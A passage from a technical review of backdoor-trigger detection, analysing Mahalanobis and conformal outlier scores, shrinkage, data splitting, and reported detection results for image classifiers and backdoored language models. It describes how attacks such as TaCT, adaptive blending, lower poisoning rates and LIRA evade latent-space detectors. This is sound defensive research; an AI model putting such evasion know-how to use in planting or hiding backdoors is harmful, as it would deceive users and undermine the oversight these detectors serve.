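A two-dimensional example shows how far the direction given by the formula for γ* can be from the trigger's true direction. Suppose clean inputs have variance 1 in both directions and their true class depends only on the sign of the first coordinate. The attacker picks a trigger that adds 12.8 to the second coordinate and will accept a 5% loss of clean accuracy. The best classifier for this trigger has a weight vector tilted 9° from the first axis towards the second, and the trigger succeeds on about 98% of inputs. The formula for γ* gives a trigger direction 9° from the first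 axis, but the true direction is 90° from it. With false alarms at 5%, a detector built on the wrong direction catches about 64% of triggered queries. A detector that measured distance from the clean mean would catch practically all of them, since the trigger moves every query by 12.8 standard deviations.

We also learn little about poisoning from the idealised attack. If the clean data vary equally in all directions, γ* succeeds with probability Φ(c) on every linear classifier, even an unpoisoned one, so an attacker free to use that trigger would not need a backdoor.

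Xian and colleagues present these theorems as technical insight and state that their practical algorithm does not depend on the theorems' assumptions. They also computed the optimal score with the real trigger in place of γ*, and its average differed clearly between clean and triggered data for a range of attacks. This supports using the likelihood ratio as a score when the defender already knows the trigger.

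### Distance from the clean mean

The practical score keeps only the part of the formula that a defender can estimate, the distance from the clean data. Let z be the latent representation of a query, μ the mean of the n clean validation representations and S their sample covariance matrix. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

(z − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(z − μ).

Dividing by the covariance puts all directions on a common scale. If clean representations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a shift of 5 adds 0.25 to the score in the first direction and 25 in the second.

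To compute the score, the defender has to invert S, and the inverse is unreliable when the number of dimensions d is close to n. The eigenvalues of S are the variances of the clean sample along a set of perpendicular directions. Inverting S replaces each variance with its reciprocal, so if a variance is underestimated, its weight in the score is too large.

ResNet18, the image classifier in Xian and colleagues' main experiments, has a 512-dimensional representation. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the covariance eigenvalues estimated from 1,000 examples would still range from about 0.08 to 2.9, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about large random matrices. The inverse covariance matrix would then give some directions 36 times the weight of others with the same true variance.

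S has no inverse when there are more dimensions than examples. Xian and colleagues used a layer with 4,096 dimensions for another classifier, VGG19. After the mean is subtracted, 1,000 vectors span at most 999 directions, so the sample has no variance in at least 3,097 others. A common workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which *Igeood* (2022) describes for a related Mahalanobis score. The pseudo-inverse gives those directions zero weight, so a query could lie arbitrarily far from every clean example along one of them without raising its score.

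Xian and colleagues use shrinkage instead. They replace S with

(1 − β)S + β(Tr(S)/d)I,

where Tr(S)/d is the average of the eigenvalues, I is the identity matrix and β is a number between 0 and 1. The directions stay the same, and each eigenvalue λ moves part of the way towards the average λ̄:

λ → (1 − β)λ + βλ̄.

With β = 0.5, the range in the ResNet18 example narrows from 0.08–2.9 to 0.54–1.97, and a direction with no sample variance receives half the average variance. The shrinkage makes the matrix invertible and its inverse much less sensitive to chance. The "SCM" in CBD-SCM stands for the resulting score, shrunk-covariance Mahalanobis. Xian and colleagues set β to 0.5 for their two main image datasets after checking it on a split of the validation set.

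Shrinkage also discards real information. At β = 1 the score is the squared Euclidean distance multiplied by a constant, and smaller values of β give a score between the two kinds of distance. If the true variance of clean representations in some direction is only 1% of the average, then without shrinkage a squared shift in that direction has 100 times the weight it would have in an average direction. With β = 0.5 it has about twice the weight. A trigger that moves representations in a direction where clean ones hardly vary should be easy to detect, but shrinkage greatly reduces the shift's effect on the score.

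The published results show some of this downside. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, raising β from 0.3 to 0.6 lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.71 for SIG, an attack that overlays a sinusoidal pattern, and from 0.77 to 0.67 for TaCT, an attack whose trigger works only on images from chosen classes. The AUROC for BadNets stayed at 1.0. Xian and colleagues call the variation across values of β minimal, which is true for most of their attacks but not for SIG and TaCT.

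### The cost of not knowing the trigger

The practical score looks like half of the optimal one, but the two measure different things. Multiplying out the optimal score for a trigger γ gives

xᵀΣ⁻¹x − (x − γ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − γ) = 2γᵀΣ⁻¹x − γᵀΣ⁻¹γ.

The squared Mahalanobis distance, xᵀΣ⁻¹x, cancels, and the last term is the same for every query, so the optimal detector measures only how far a query has moved in one direction.

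How much this matters depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose clean representations are Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, and the trigger shifts each one by a vector of squared Mahalanobis length 16, which is four standard deviations in the direction of the shift. The defender allows a false alarm rate of 5%.

The likelihood ratio reduces each query to one number. After rescaling, that number has a standard normal distribution for clean queries and the same distribution shifted up by 4 for triggered ones. With a threshold of 1.645, the detection rate is Φ(4 − 1.645), or 99%, regardless of the number of dimensions.

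The distance score is a sum of d squares. For clean queries, each term is the square of a standard normal variable, so the score has a chi-squared distribution with mean d and variance 2d. The trigger adds 16 to the score on average.

| Dimensions | Mean clean score | Standard deviation | Threshold for 5% false alarms | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6.0 | 96% |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 67.5 | 43% |
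| 512 | 512 | 32 | 566 | 13% |

A squared shift of 16 is eight standard deviations of the clean score in two dimensions but only half a standard deviation in 512, because the score then includes random variation from 511 directions that the trigger does not affect. Detecting 95% of triggered queries in 512 dimensions would require a squared shift of about 116, more than seven times as large.

This limitation comes from not knowing the trigger's effect in advance, rather than from the Mahalanobis distance itself. For Gaussian data with a known covariance, no score that treats all directions alike after rescaling has a higher detection rate. A defender can do better only with some idea of where triggers tend to push representations.

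Shrinkage builds in such an idea because it gives more weight to directions with high clean variance. Suppose ten of the 512 directions each have 50 times the average variance and the other 502 share the rest. With β = 0.5, nearly all the random variation in the score comes from those ten. The detection rate for the same four-standard-deviation shift rises from 13% to roughly 80% if the shift lies along one of the ten, but drops to about 6%, barely above the false alarm rate, if it lies along one of the other 502.

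### When a query moves into another class's cluster

The calculation so far treats clean representations as a single Gaussian. In a trained classifier they form clusters, one for each class, but SCM summarises them with one mean and one covariance. The mean may lie in the empty space between clusters, and the covariance includes the distances between them.

Suppose the latent space has one dimension, with stop signs clustered around −5 and speed-limit signs around +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 26. A triggered stop sign lands at 2, which is on the speed-limit side but three standard deviations from the centre of that cluster. Its squared distance from the overall mean, divided by the overall variance, is 4/26, or 0.15, which is lower than the score of 99.9% of clean signs. The query looks exceptionally normal because this score measures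 closeness to the overall mean, where there are almost no clean signs.

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) splits a representation into an identity shared by its class and a variation around it, such as lighting or pose. The overall covariance is the sum of the variation within classes and the differences between them, so it is large in the directions that separate classes. A Mahalanobis distance that uses this covariance gives those directions little weight, but a trigger that makes a model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs has to move representations in one of them.

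A pooled score can still work if triggered queries end up away from all the clusters, and Tang and colleagues found that they often do. In traffic-sign models with ordinary backdoors, triggered images and real members of the target class formed visibly separate groups. The trigger dominated the representation so much that the model assigned at least 98.7% of random, meaningless images carrying it to the target class. Tang and colleagues' own attack, TaCT, weakens this dominance by adding training images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the model has to learn a combination of trigger and image content. In a two-dimensional plot of the representations, triggered images then mingled with the target class.

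The usual remedy for clustered data is the class-conditional score that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It measures the distance to the nearest class mean:

min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀW⁻¹(z − μ_c),

where μ_c is the mean of class c and W is the average covariance within classes. In the one-dimensional example the triggered stop sign now scores 9, higher than 99.7% of clean signs.

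This score fits best when every class is Gaussian and all classes share one covariance. Lee and colleagues argued for that model by pointing out that, under it, the correct class probabilities have the same softmax form that neural networks compute. But a network can also compute a softmax on representations with quite different shapes, so the softmax form doesn't show that the classes are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues say only that the representations "might" be Gaussian, and they support the idea with experiments in which assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the network's own output. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers as the unusual inputs, the score had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the network's confidence in its top class.

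Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, checked the Gaussian model on large image classifiers and found that it often fails. At a 5% false alarm rate, the class-conditional score missed 58% of unusual images with one classifier and 31% with a less accurate one. In the more accurate classifier, the lengths of the representations varied far more than Gaussian classes would allow, and the score rose with length whether or not the images were unusual.

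Their remedy is to divide every representation by its length before computing means and covariance. This consistently improved detection of unusual images across 44 classifiers. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that the normalised score has no hyperparameters, which suits a defender with no triggered examples to tune on. Normalising also helps somewhat with detecting backdoors. Keenan and colleagues compared the plain and normalised scores on eight backdoored language models or training checkpoints, and the normalised score had the higher AUROC each time, though sometimes only slightly.

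Another variant, the relative Mahalanobis score, subtracts a query's distance under one Gaussian fitted to all classes from its distance to the nearest class. Müller and Hein trace it to earlier work that justified it as a likelihood ratio. The broad Gaussian stands in for the unknown distribution of unusual inputs, but this is a guess about p₁, and a backdoor attacker's inputs need not match it.

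Estimating class means also requires validation data. With 1,000 examples spread over the 43 classes of GTSRB, a class has about 23 on average. In 512 dimensions, the error in a mean estimated from 23 examples has an average squared Mahalanobis length of 512/23, or about 22, which is larger than the trigger's shift of 16 in the earlier calculation. Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class would require far more data, which is a practical reason to share one across classes.

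### Neighbours, reconstructions and paths through the layers

Several other scores drop the Gaussian model altogether. Each catches a trigger only under its own conditions:

| Score | What it measures | A triggered query scores high only if |
|---|---|---|
| Single Mahalanobis (SCM) | distance from the overall clean mean | it lies outside the whole clean cloud |
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis | distance from the nearest class mean | it lies outside every class cluster |
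| Nearest neighbour | distance to the k-th closest clean example | few clean examples lie near it |
| Reconstruction (VAE) | error after compressing and rebuilding the vector | its structure differs from that of clean vectors |
| Layer trajectory (TED) | closeness to the predicted class at each layer | it reaches that class by an unusual route |

A nearest-neighbour score can follow clusters of any shape, and it would give a high score to a query in the empty space between two clusters. But it needs enough clean examples to cover every region where clean queries occur. A rare but harmless kind of query that the validation set hardly covers will have no close neighbours and will look suspicious. Keenan and colleagues list standard results for networks trained on CIFAR-100, in which the nearest-neighbour score detected unusual images that resemble the training data with an AUROC of 0.80, compared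 with 0.59 for the Mahalanobis score. Those images contained no triggers, so the gap may not hold for backdoors.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a network that compresses a vector to a few numbers and then rebuilds it. The defender trains it on clean representations and uses the reconstruction error as the score. The method relies on clean representations having learnable regularities that triggered ones lack. If the autoencoder can also rebuild triggered representations accurately, their scores will be low. The autoencoder also has many parameters to fit. In Keenan and colleagues' comparison, it had more than 4,000 clean examples, over four times the size of Xian and colleagues' default validation set.

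The trajectory score, Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED), uses more than one layer. As *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the detector sorts the clean examples at each layer by their distance from the query and records the rank of the first one that belongs to the query's predicted class. A clean speed-limit sign might have ranks of 3, 1, 1 and 1 over four layers. A triggered stop sign that the model classifies as a speed-limit sign might have ranks of 60, 45, 12 and 1, because it resembles other stop signs until the trigger takes effect. An outlier detector fitted to the rank sequences of clean examples then converts the query's sequence into a score.

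TED can thus catch a query that looks normal at the last layer if its path through the earlier layers was unusual. It needs labelled clean examples and access to many layers, and it assumes that clean inputs stay close to their own class throughout the network. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), a 2026 detector for language models, also scores changes between layers.

Pooling the classes is also a problem for detectors that use trajectories. Mo and colleagues point out that an outlier detector fitted to all classes together has to accept every trajectory that is normal for any class, so a triggered query can pass even if its trajectory is unusual for its predicted class. They fitted one outlier detector per class and gave more weight to layers that separate the classes well. Against an attack on GTSRB designed to blend in with clean data, the F1 score, which combines the detection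 rate with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 60% to 98%. Their experiments required 200 clean examples per class, or 8,600 for all 43 classes.

A trigger can also cause deviations too small to stand out at any single layer. *TED++* (2025) reconstructs the query's whole trajectory from the typical patterns of clean trajectories and measures the error, so that many small deviations add up to a large one.

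No score is best in all of these comparisons. Keenan and colleagues tested four scores on language models trained to give a hostile reply whenever a fixed tag appeared in the prompt. On the fully trained version of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, all four had similar AUROCs: 0.94 for Mahalanobis, 0.95 for its normalised version, 0.96 for the VAE and 0.97 for TED. On Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, TED dropped to 0.83 and the others reached 0.97 or more. When the trigger on Gemma was instead a biography that identified the user as a software engineer, TED had an AUROC of 0.76, the two Mahalanobis scores had 0.55 and 0.58, and the VAE had 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

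A defender has no triggered queries, so they cannot run such a comparison on the model in question. One option is to use two scores that rely on different assumptions and flag a query if either is too high. The false alarm bound still holds if each detector gets half of α and half of δ, since the two false alarm rates then add up to at most α and the two failure probabilities to at most δ. With the binomial rule and α = δ = 0.05, this raises the smallest workable validation set from 59 examples to 146. Each detector also needs a higher threshold than it would alone, so the second score has to catch enough additional triggered queries to make up for those the first now misses.

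## What goes wrong when the same clean data fit the score and set the threshold?

The bound on false alarms assumes exchangeable scores, but CBD-SCM, as Xian and colleagues define it, uses the same validation examples to estimate its mean and covariance and to set the threshold. Each example pulls the mean towards itself and stretches the covariance in its own direction, so it appears closer to the centre than a new clean query does. The threshold is therefore too low, and the detector flags too many clean queries.

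The same problem arises in prediction. In *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a "naive" method that estimates a model's error on new data from its errors on its training data. They expect it to fail in ordinary practice, not only in contrived cases. Xian and colleagues' theorem does not cover using the same clean data for both steps, because it requires independent validation scores, and scores fitted to the same data are not independent.

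### A worked example without shrinkage

For Gaussian data the size of the error follows from standard formulas. The figures here come from a calculation, not a reported experiment. Take n = 1,000 validation examples and d = 512 dimensions, as for ResNet18, and set the shrinkage β to zero. Write zᵢ for the latent representation of validation example i and sᵢ for its squared Mahalanobis distance. The sample covariance S is the sum of the products (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ divided by n − 1, so the scores have a fixed total:

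Σ sᵢ = (n − 1) Tr(S⁻¹S) = (n − 1)d.

Their average is therefore (n − 1)d/n, or about 511, whatever the data look like.

The scores also have a ceiling. Let tᵢ be the score that example i would get if the defender left it out when computing the mean and covariance. A standard formula for updating a matrix inverse gives

tᵢ = n²(n − 2)sᵢ / [(n − 1)((n − 1)² − n sᵢ)].

Since tᵢ is finite and cannot be negative, the denominator must be positive, so sᵢ stays below (n − 1)²/n, which is about 998.

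A new clean query played no part in the fit. Its distance from μ includes the error in μ, which adds a factor of 1 + 1/n. For Gaussian data, S⁻¹ is also too large on average, by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − d − 2). The query's average score is

(1 + 1/n) · d · (n − 1)/(n − d − 2) ≈ 1,053.

| | Validation example | New clean query |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 511 | 1,053 |
| Standard deviation | 22 | 95 |
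| Upper limit | 998 | none |

A threshold that 5% of the validation scores exceed would be about 548, and the highest of the 1,000 scores would typically be about 584. Nearly every clean query scores above both. Even a threshold of 998, the highest possible validation score, would flag about 71% of clean queries. A 5% false alarm rate requires a threshold of about 1,215.

Using more clean data reduces the problem slowly. With 10,000 examples in 512 dimensions, the average score is 512 on the fitting data and 540 on new clean queries, and a nominal 5% threshold still flags about 24% of clean queries. For n examples in d dimensions, the gap between the averages is roughly d²/n, while the standard deviation of the scores is roughly √(2d). Reducing the gap to a tenth of a standard deviation in 512 dimensions therefore takes about 80,000 examples.

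When the latent representation has more dimensions than there are validation examples, as with VGG19, a defender who used the pseudo-inverse would give all 1,000 validation examples the same score, 998. A threshold based on those scores would be meaningless.

### How far shrinkage closes the gap

Shrinkage gives each example less influence on the matrix that scores it. To a good approximation, an example with held-out score t gets the score

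s ≈ t / (1 + (1 − β)t/n)

when the defender includes it in the fit. Raising β reduces the factor 1 − β directly. It also tends to reduce t, because directions in which clean data hardly vary then count for little.

The false positive rate depends on how the variance is spread across directions. If all 512 directions have the same variance and β = 0.5, the average score is 447 for validation examples and 577 for new clean queries, so a nominal 5% threshold still flags about 99% of clean queries. In the earlier example, where ten directions each have 50 times the average variance, the average scores are about 42 for validation examples and 43 for new clean queries, and a nominal 5% threshold flags about 6.5% of clean queries.

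Real latent representations seem to be closer to the second case. Xian and colleagues measured false alarm rates on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with β between 0.3 and 0.7, and report that the rates matched the theoretical bound throughout. But their plots cover α from 0 to 1, and on that scale a false alarm rate of 2% would be hard to tell from a 1% target.

Barber and colleagues prove that, for regression, the naive method comes close to its target error rate if the algorithm is stable, meaning that removing one training point barely changes the prediction at that point or at new points. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, is stable in both ways, and shrinking a covariance matrix has a similar effect. Stability keeps the gap between the actual and target error rates small but doesn't remove it. Even at β = 1, where the score ignores the shape of the data, the mean comes from the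 validation examples, so each lies slightly closer to it than it would if left out.

### Choosing β with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

Xian and colleagues knew that an unstable covariance estimate could make validation and future scores differ, and they chose β to prevent this. They split the validation set into a larger part D₁ and a smaller part D₂, fitted the score on D₁, and searched for a β at which the scores of D₁ and D₂ seemed to have the same distribution. They rejected a β if a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two empirical distribution functions, gave a p-value below 0.05. After ten repetitions, they chose a β of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, 0.7 for text, and 0.1 for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

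Failing to reject does not show that the distributions are equal. With 700 fitted and 300 held-out scores, the test rejects only if the gap between the two distributions exceeds about 9 percentage points. If the scores are normal and the held-out scores are higher by just under a quarter of a standard deviation, the test would often miss the difference, but a nominal 5% false alarm rate would really be about 8%, and a nominal 1% rate about 1.8%. Having fewer held-out scores makes a bad β easier to accept. With a 900/100 split, the gap has to exceed 14 points. Trying several values of β until one passes also makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance.

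The test is also unnecessary, because the guarantee holds without it if the defender fits the score on D₁, fixes β in advance, and sets the threshold from the scores of D₂ alone.

### Splitting the clean data

The simplest remedy is to fit the score on one part of the clean data and calibrate the threshold on the rest. The score function is then fixed before calibration, so exchangeability holds. If the examples are independent draws, the calibration-conditional guarantee holds too. Bates and colleagues split their data for this reason and note that splitting also takes the least computation.

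Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for each step. With 700 examples for fitting and 300 for calibration, the binomial rule at α = δ = 0.05 sets the threshold at the 292nd lowest score, and the false alarm rate is 3.0% on average, compared with 3.9% with all 1,000. The mean and covariance estimates are also less accurate, which can lower the detection rate. Shrinkage still helps with those estimates, but the false alarm bound no longer depends on it.

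The fitting data can come from almost anywhere. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the user may build the score from these data in any way, provided the calibration data and the query remain exchangeable given the fitting data. A defender could fit the mean and covariance on similar public images and save every trusted example for calibration. If some of the public images contained triggers, the detector might miss more attacks, but the false alarm bound would still hold.

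### Refitting for every query

Full conformal prediction avoids the split by treating the query like every other example. The defender adds the query to the n clean examples, computes the mean and covariance from all n + 1, scores all n + 1 with them, and computes the conformal p-value. In the worked example, a clean query and the validation examples would all have an average score of 511. The rank argument applies exactly, so the false alarm rate is at most α on average over validation sets.

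Barber and colleagues say this method requires too much computation for most prediction problems, because it has to refit the model for every test point and every possible label. An outlier test has no labels to try, so it needs only one refit per query. For a Mahalanobis score, the refit only updates an existing solution, even with shrinkage. At n = 1,000 and d = 512, that takes a couple of million multiplications, far fewer than ResNet18 needs to process one image. A variational autoencoder, however, would have to be retrained for each query.

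The guarantee is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average over draws of the clean data and the query. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for some score functions, full conformal prediction can fail badly on an unlucky dataset of any size. Their counterexample is artificial, and a covariance estimate is much better behaved, but a defender who wants a proven bound for one particular validation set still has to split the data.

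### Leave-one-out and cross-conformal calibration

Leave-one-out methods use every example both to fit the score and to set the threshold, but never score an example with a fit that included it. Barber and colleagues' version for regression is the jackknife+. For outlier detection, the same approach fits the score n times, each time leaving out one example i, and uses that fit to score both i and the query. The conformal p-value is then computed from the number of examples i that score at least as high as the query under the fit that left out i. Cross-conformal methods leave out a group at a time, so they need only K fits for K groups.

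For the leave-one-out version, the proven bound on the error rate is 2α instead of α. Full conformal prediction ranks all the points by a single fit, so only a fraction α of them can be in the top α. The leave-one-out version compares each pair under a different fit, so A can score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. More than a fraction α of the points can then each score higher than nearly all the others. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this share is at most 2α and give a pattern of comparisons that almost reaches it. In practice the error rate is usually close to α, but a defender who wants a proven error rate of at most 5% has to set α to 2.5%.

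The ordinary jackknife is simpler. It takes the threshold from the leave-one-out scores but scores the query with the fit to all n examples. LCF, the detector for language models, also uses a leave-one-out threshold. Barber and colleagues show that the jackknife has no general guarantee and can do very badly in least-squares regression when n is close to d. It works much better in the Gaussian example, where the average score is 1,055 for left-out examples and 1,053 for new clean queries. The formula for tᵢ gives all the leave-one-out scores from a single fit.

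*Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) compared these methods with splitting on eight datasets, aiming to keep the share of false alarms among flagged examples at 10%. The gains were largest on small datasets. On one with 223 examples, a nearest-neighbour detector caught 7% of anomalies with splitting and 60% with the jackknife+, and the share of false alarms stayed within the target. On one with 6,435 examples, detection rose only from 35% to about 36%.

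Hennhöfer and Preisach describe their p-values as heuristic approximations with no finite-sample proof. This slightly understates what is known about the jackknife+ version, because the 2α bound in Angelopoulos and colleagues' book holds for any score that ignores the order of its training data. Their caution is justified for versions that score the query with a separate fit to all the data. In one of these, based on bootstrap samples, 19% of the flags on one dataset were false alarms, nearly twice the target.

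| Method | Fits needed | Average false alarm bound | Bound for the defender's own validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data for both jobs | 1 | none | none |
| Splitting | 1 | α | α, with probability 1 − δ |
| Full conformal | 1 per query | α | none in general |
| Jackknife+ | n | 2α | none in general |
| Cross-conformal, K groups | K | slightly above 2α | 2α plus a margin |
| Ordinary jackknife | n + 1 | none without stability | none in general |

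The margin for cross-conformal methods is √(2 ln(K/δ)/(n/K)). With n = 1,000 examples, K = 5 groups and δ = 0.05, the margin is 21 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

### Which method suits which n and d?

With about 1,000 clean examples and 512 dimensions, the best choice is to split the data between fitting the score and setting the threshold. The defender should set aside the calibration part first and use the rest for fitting, because the target false-positive rate determines the minimum calibration size. At δ = 0.05, a 5% target requires at least 59 examples and a 1% target requires at least 299. Unless the fitting part has many times more examples than dimensions, the score also needs shrinkage or a lower-dimensional representation chosen using the fitting part.

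With only a hundred or two examples, splitting leaves too little data to fit the score or set the threshold well. Full conformal prediction is then the better choice for a Mahalanobis score, if a bound on the average is acceptable. For a score that takes a lot of compute to train, cross-conformal calibration at α/2 is a reasonable compromise. Using the same data to fit the score and set the threshold becomes nearly harmless only when n is very large, and a defender with that much data can easily split it.

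### Tuning on the calibration data

Splitting the clean data does not help if the defender uses the calibration part to choose the layer, β or the type of score. Suppose they try 20 score functions, calibrate each for 1% false alarms on the same 1,000 examples, and keep the one with the lowest threshold relative to its usual range. They are then more likely to pick a score for which the calibration examples happened to look unusually normal. If the 20 scores were independent and the defender always picked the one with the highest true false alarm rate, that rate would average about 1.7%.

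The defender can avoid this by using only the fitting part to make all such choices. They can also calibrate each candidate with a failure probability of δ/20, so that all 20 bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. They can then pick any candidate after seeing the results, but the smallest workable calibration set for a 1% target grows from 299 examples to 597.

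## How well did the method detect triggers in image and text classifiers?

No theorem bounds how many triggered queries a conformal detector catches, so detection rates have to be measured, and the results have been mixed. In 2023, Xian and colleagues reported that CBD-SCM separated clean and triggered images almost perfectly for most attacks. In 2026, other researchers applied a conformal threshold to a similar Mahalanobis score in text classifiers and caught fewer than 10% of triggered inputs in more than half of their test cases.

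### The 2023 experiments

Xian and colleagues trained backdoored ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, and backdoored BERT models on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. They repeated every experiment ten times. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB the attacks succeeded on more than 98% of triggered images, except for SIG and Adaptive Blend, which succeeded on about 80%.

The table gives AUROCs on eight of the ten image attacks for CBD-SCM, STRIP, and a score based on plain Euclidean distance in the latent space. STRIP blends images and measures how much the predictions vary.

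| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10: SCM | STRIP | Euclidean | GTSRB: SCM | STRIP | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Blended | faint second image | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| SIG | sinusoidal stripes, labels left correct | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| SSBA | invisible pattern, different for each image | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
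| WaNet | slight warping | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| TaCT | patch that works only on chosen classes | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Adaptive Blend | faint image, designed to blend in with clean data in the latent space | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Adaptive Patch | patches, with the same design aim | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

For the other two attacks, TrojanNN and Dynamic, CBD-SCM reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on both datasets. It matched or beat every baseline throughout. The low AUROC for TaCT on traffic signs is consistent with the weakness of using a single mean and covariance, since TaCT moves triggered images among real members of the target class. The 0.76 for SIG may slightly understate the detector's performance. The attack failed on a fifth of the triggered images. If those images were counted as triggered but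 scored like clean ones, the AUROC for the successful ones would be about 0.83.

If the Euclidean baseline measures distance from the clean mean, it is the same as CBD-SCM with β = 1. The increase from 0.22 to 0.99 on SSBA would then come entirely from the covariance matrix, which gives less weight to the directions in which clean images vary most. This is good evidence for the Mahalanobis form of the score, at least on images.

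The text results are weaker. On SST-2, CBD-SCM, which uses the Mahalanobis score, clearly beat STRIP. But under the SOS attack, which needs several trigger words to appear together, it did worse than the two other latent-space scores, one Euclidean and the other based on mean absolute deviation. On IMDB, CBD-SCM beat all three baselines.

### Where does the "300%" come from?

According to the paper's abstract, the method improves AUROC by up to 300% over the state of the art, which the introduction identifies as STRIP. However, the largest gain over STRIP in the table is 164%, from 0.33 to 0.87 for Adaptive Patch on GTSRB. Gains exceed 300% only over the two latent-distance baselines, for example from 0.22 to 0.99 on SSBA.

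The main table's GTSRB entries for Adaptive Patch and Adaptive Blend appear to have been swapped. At β = 0.5, the table gives AUROCs of 0.87 for Adaptive Patch and 0.99 for Adaptive Blend. In the paper's ablation, which tested other values of β, Adaptive Patch had AUROCs of 0.998 at β = 0.4 and 0.992 at β = 0.6, while Adaptive Blend had 0.91 and 0.86. If the entries were swapped, CBD-SCM's true AUROC for Adaptive Patch is about 0.99, which is three times STRIP's 0.33, or a 200% improvement. Adaptive Blend would then be the harder of the two to detect on traffic signs.

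A ratio of AUROCs is misleading when the baseline is below 0.5, the level of chance, so "350% better" overstates how much there was to gain on SSBA. The baseline's AUROC there is 0.22, which means a random triggered image scores lower than a random clean one 78% of the time. The score therefore carries information about the trigger, but in the wrong direction. Reversing it would give 0.78 and shrink CBD-SCM's advantage from 350% to 27%. The baseline still fails on SSBA, because a defender without triggered examples can't know when to reverse the score, and reversing it for every attack would turn the 0.97 on BadNets into 0.03.

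### How stable are the results?

In the ablations on both image datasets, every AUROC that changed fell as β rose, though Xian and colleagues describe the effect of β as minimal. Besides the losses for SIG and TaCT on GTSRB, the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.89 for Blended and from 0.93 to 0.86 for Adaptive Blend as β rose from 0.3 to 0.6.

The default β of 0.5 was therefore not the best value for detection. The researchers chose it using only clean data, as a real defender would have to, which counts in their favour. But a lower β also widens the gap between the scores of validation examples and new clean queries, unless the defender splits the clean data.

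Poisoning less of the training data also made some triggers harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, cutting the poisoned share from 5% to 0.3% lowered the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.88 for WaNet and from 0.97 to 0.92 for SSBA, but did not change it for BadNets or Blended. An attacker with a subtle trigger therefore has some reason to poison less data, provided the backdoor still works. Two attacks trained to evade latent-space detectors, LIRA and M-attack, lowered the AUROC on GTSRB to 0.86 and 0.82.

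### Do the plots confirm the false alarm bound?

For each attack, Xian and colleagues plotted the false alarm rate against its target α, averaged over ten repetitions, and concluded that the rates "consistently match the theoretical upper bounds". A close match is puzzling because, with 1,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05, the threshold formula includes a margin of 4.3 percentage points, so the average false alarm rate should be about that far below α. For example, a target of 50% should produce a rate of about 45.7%. The reported standard errors are below one point, so the gap should be measurable. Changing δ cannot remove it, because the margin is at least 1.9 points for any δ below 1.

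If the measured averages lie exactly on the line, the detector flagged more clean queries than its formula implies. The code may have left out the margin, or using the same examples to fit the score and set the threshold may have raised the false alarm rate by a similar amount. The averages are consistent with either explanation. If "match" only means that the points lie close to the line, the gap implied by the formula may be there but hard to see on axes that run from 0 to 1.

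Averages also can't test the "with probability 1 − δ" part of the guarantee, which concerns how many validation sets lead to a rate above α. If the average equals α, a good share of the runs normally exceeded it, as with the naive threshold that Tong and colleagues simulated. A proper test would count violations over hundreds of validation sets. Ten are too few, because a method that broke its bound 20% of the time would still have an 11% chance of showing no violation in ten runs.

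### What an AUROC leaves out

The AUROC equals the detection rate averaged over all false alarm rates from 0% to 100%. False alarm rates up to 1% contribute at most 0.01 to this average, so a detector can have an AUROC of 0.99 and still detect no triggers at a 1% false alarm rate.

Real score distributions are less extreme, but the effect is still large. Suppose clean and triggered scores are both normally distributed with the same spread. Each AUROC then corresponds to one detection rate at each false alarm rate:

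| AUROC | Detection at 5% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.96 | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| 0.92 | 63% | 37% | 13% |
| 0.71 | 19% | 6% | 1% |

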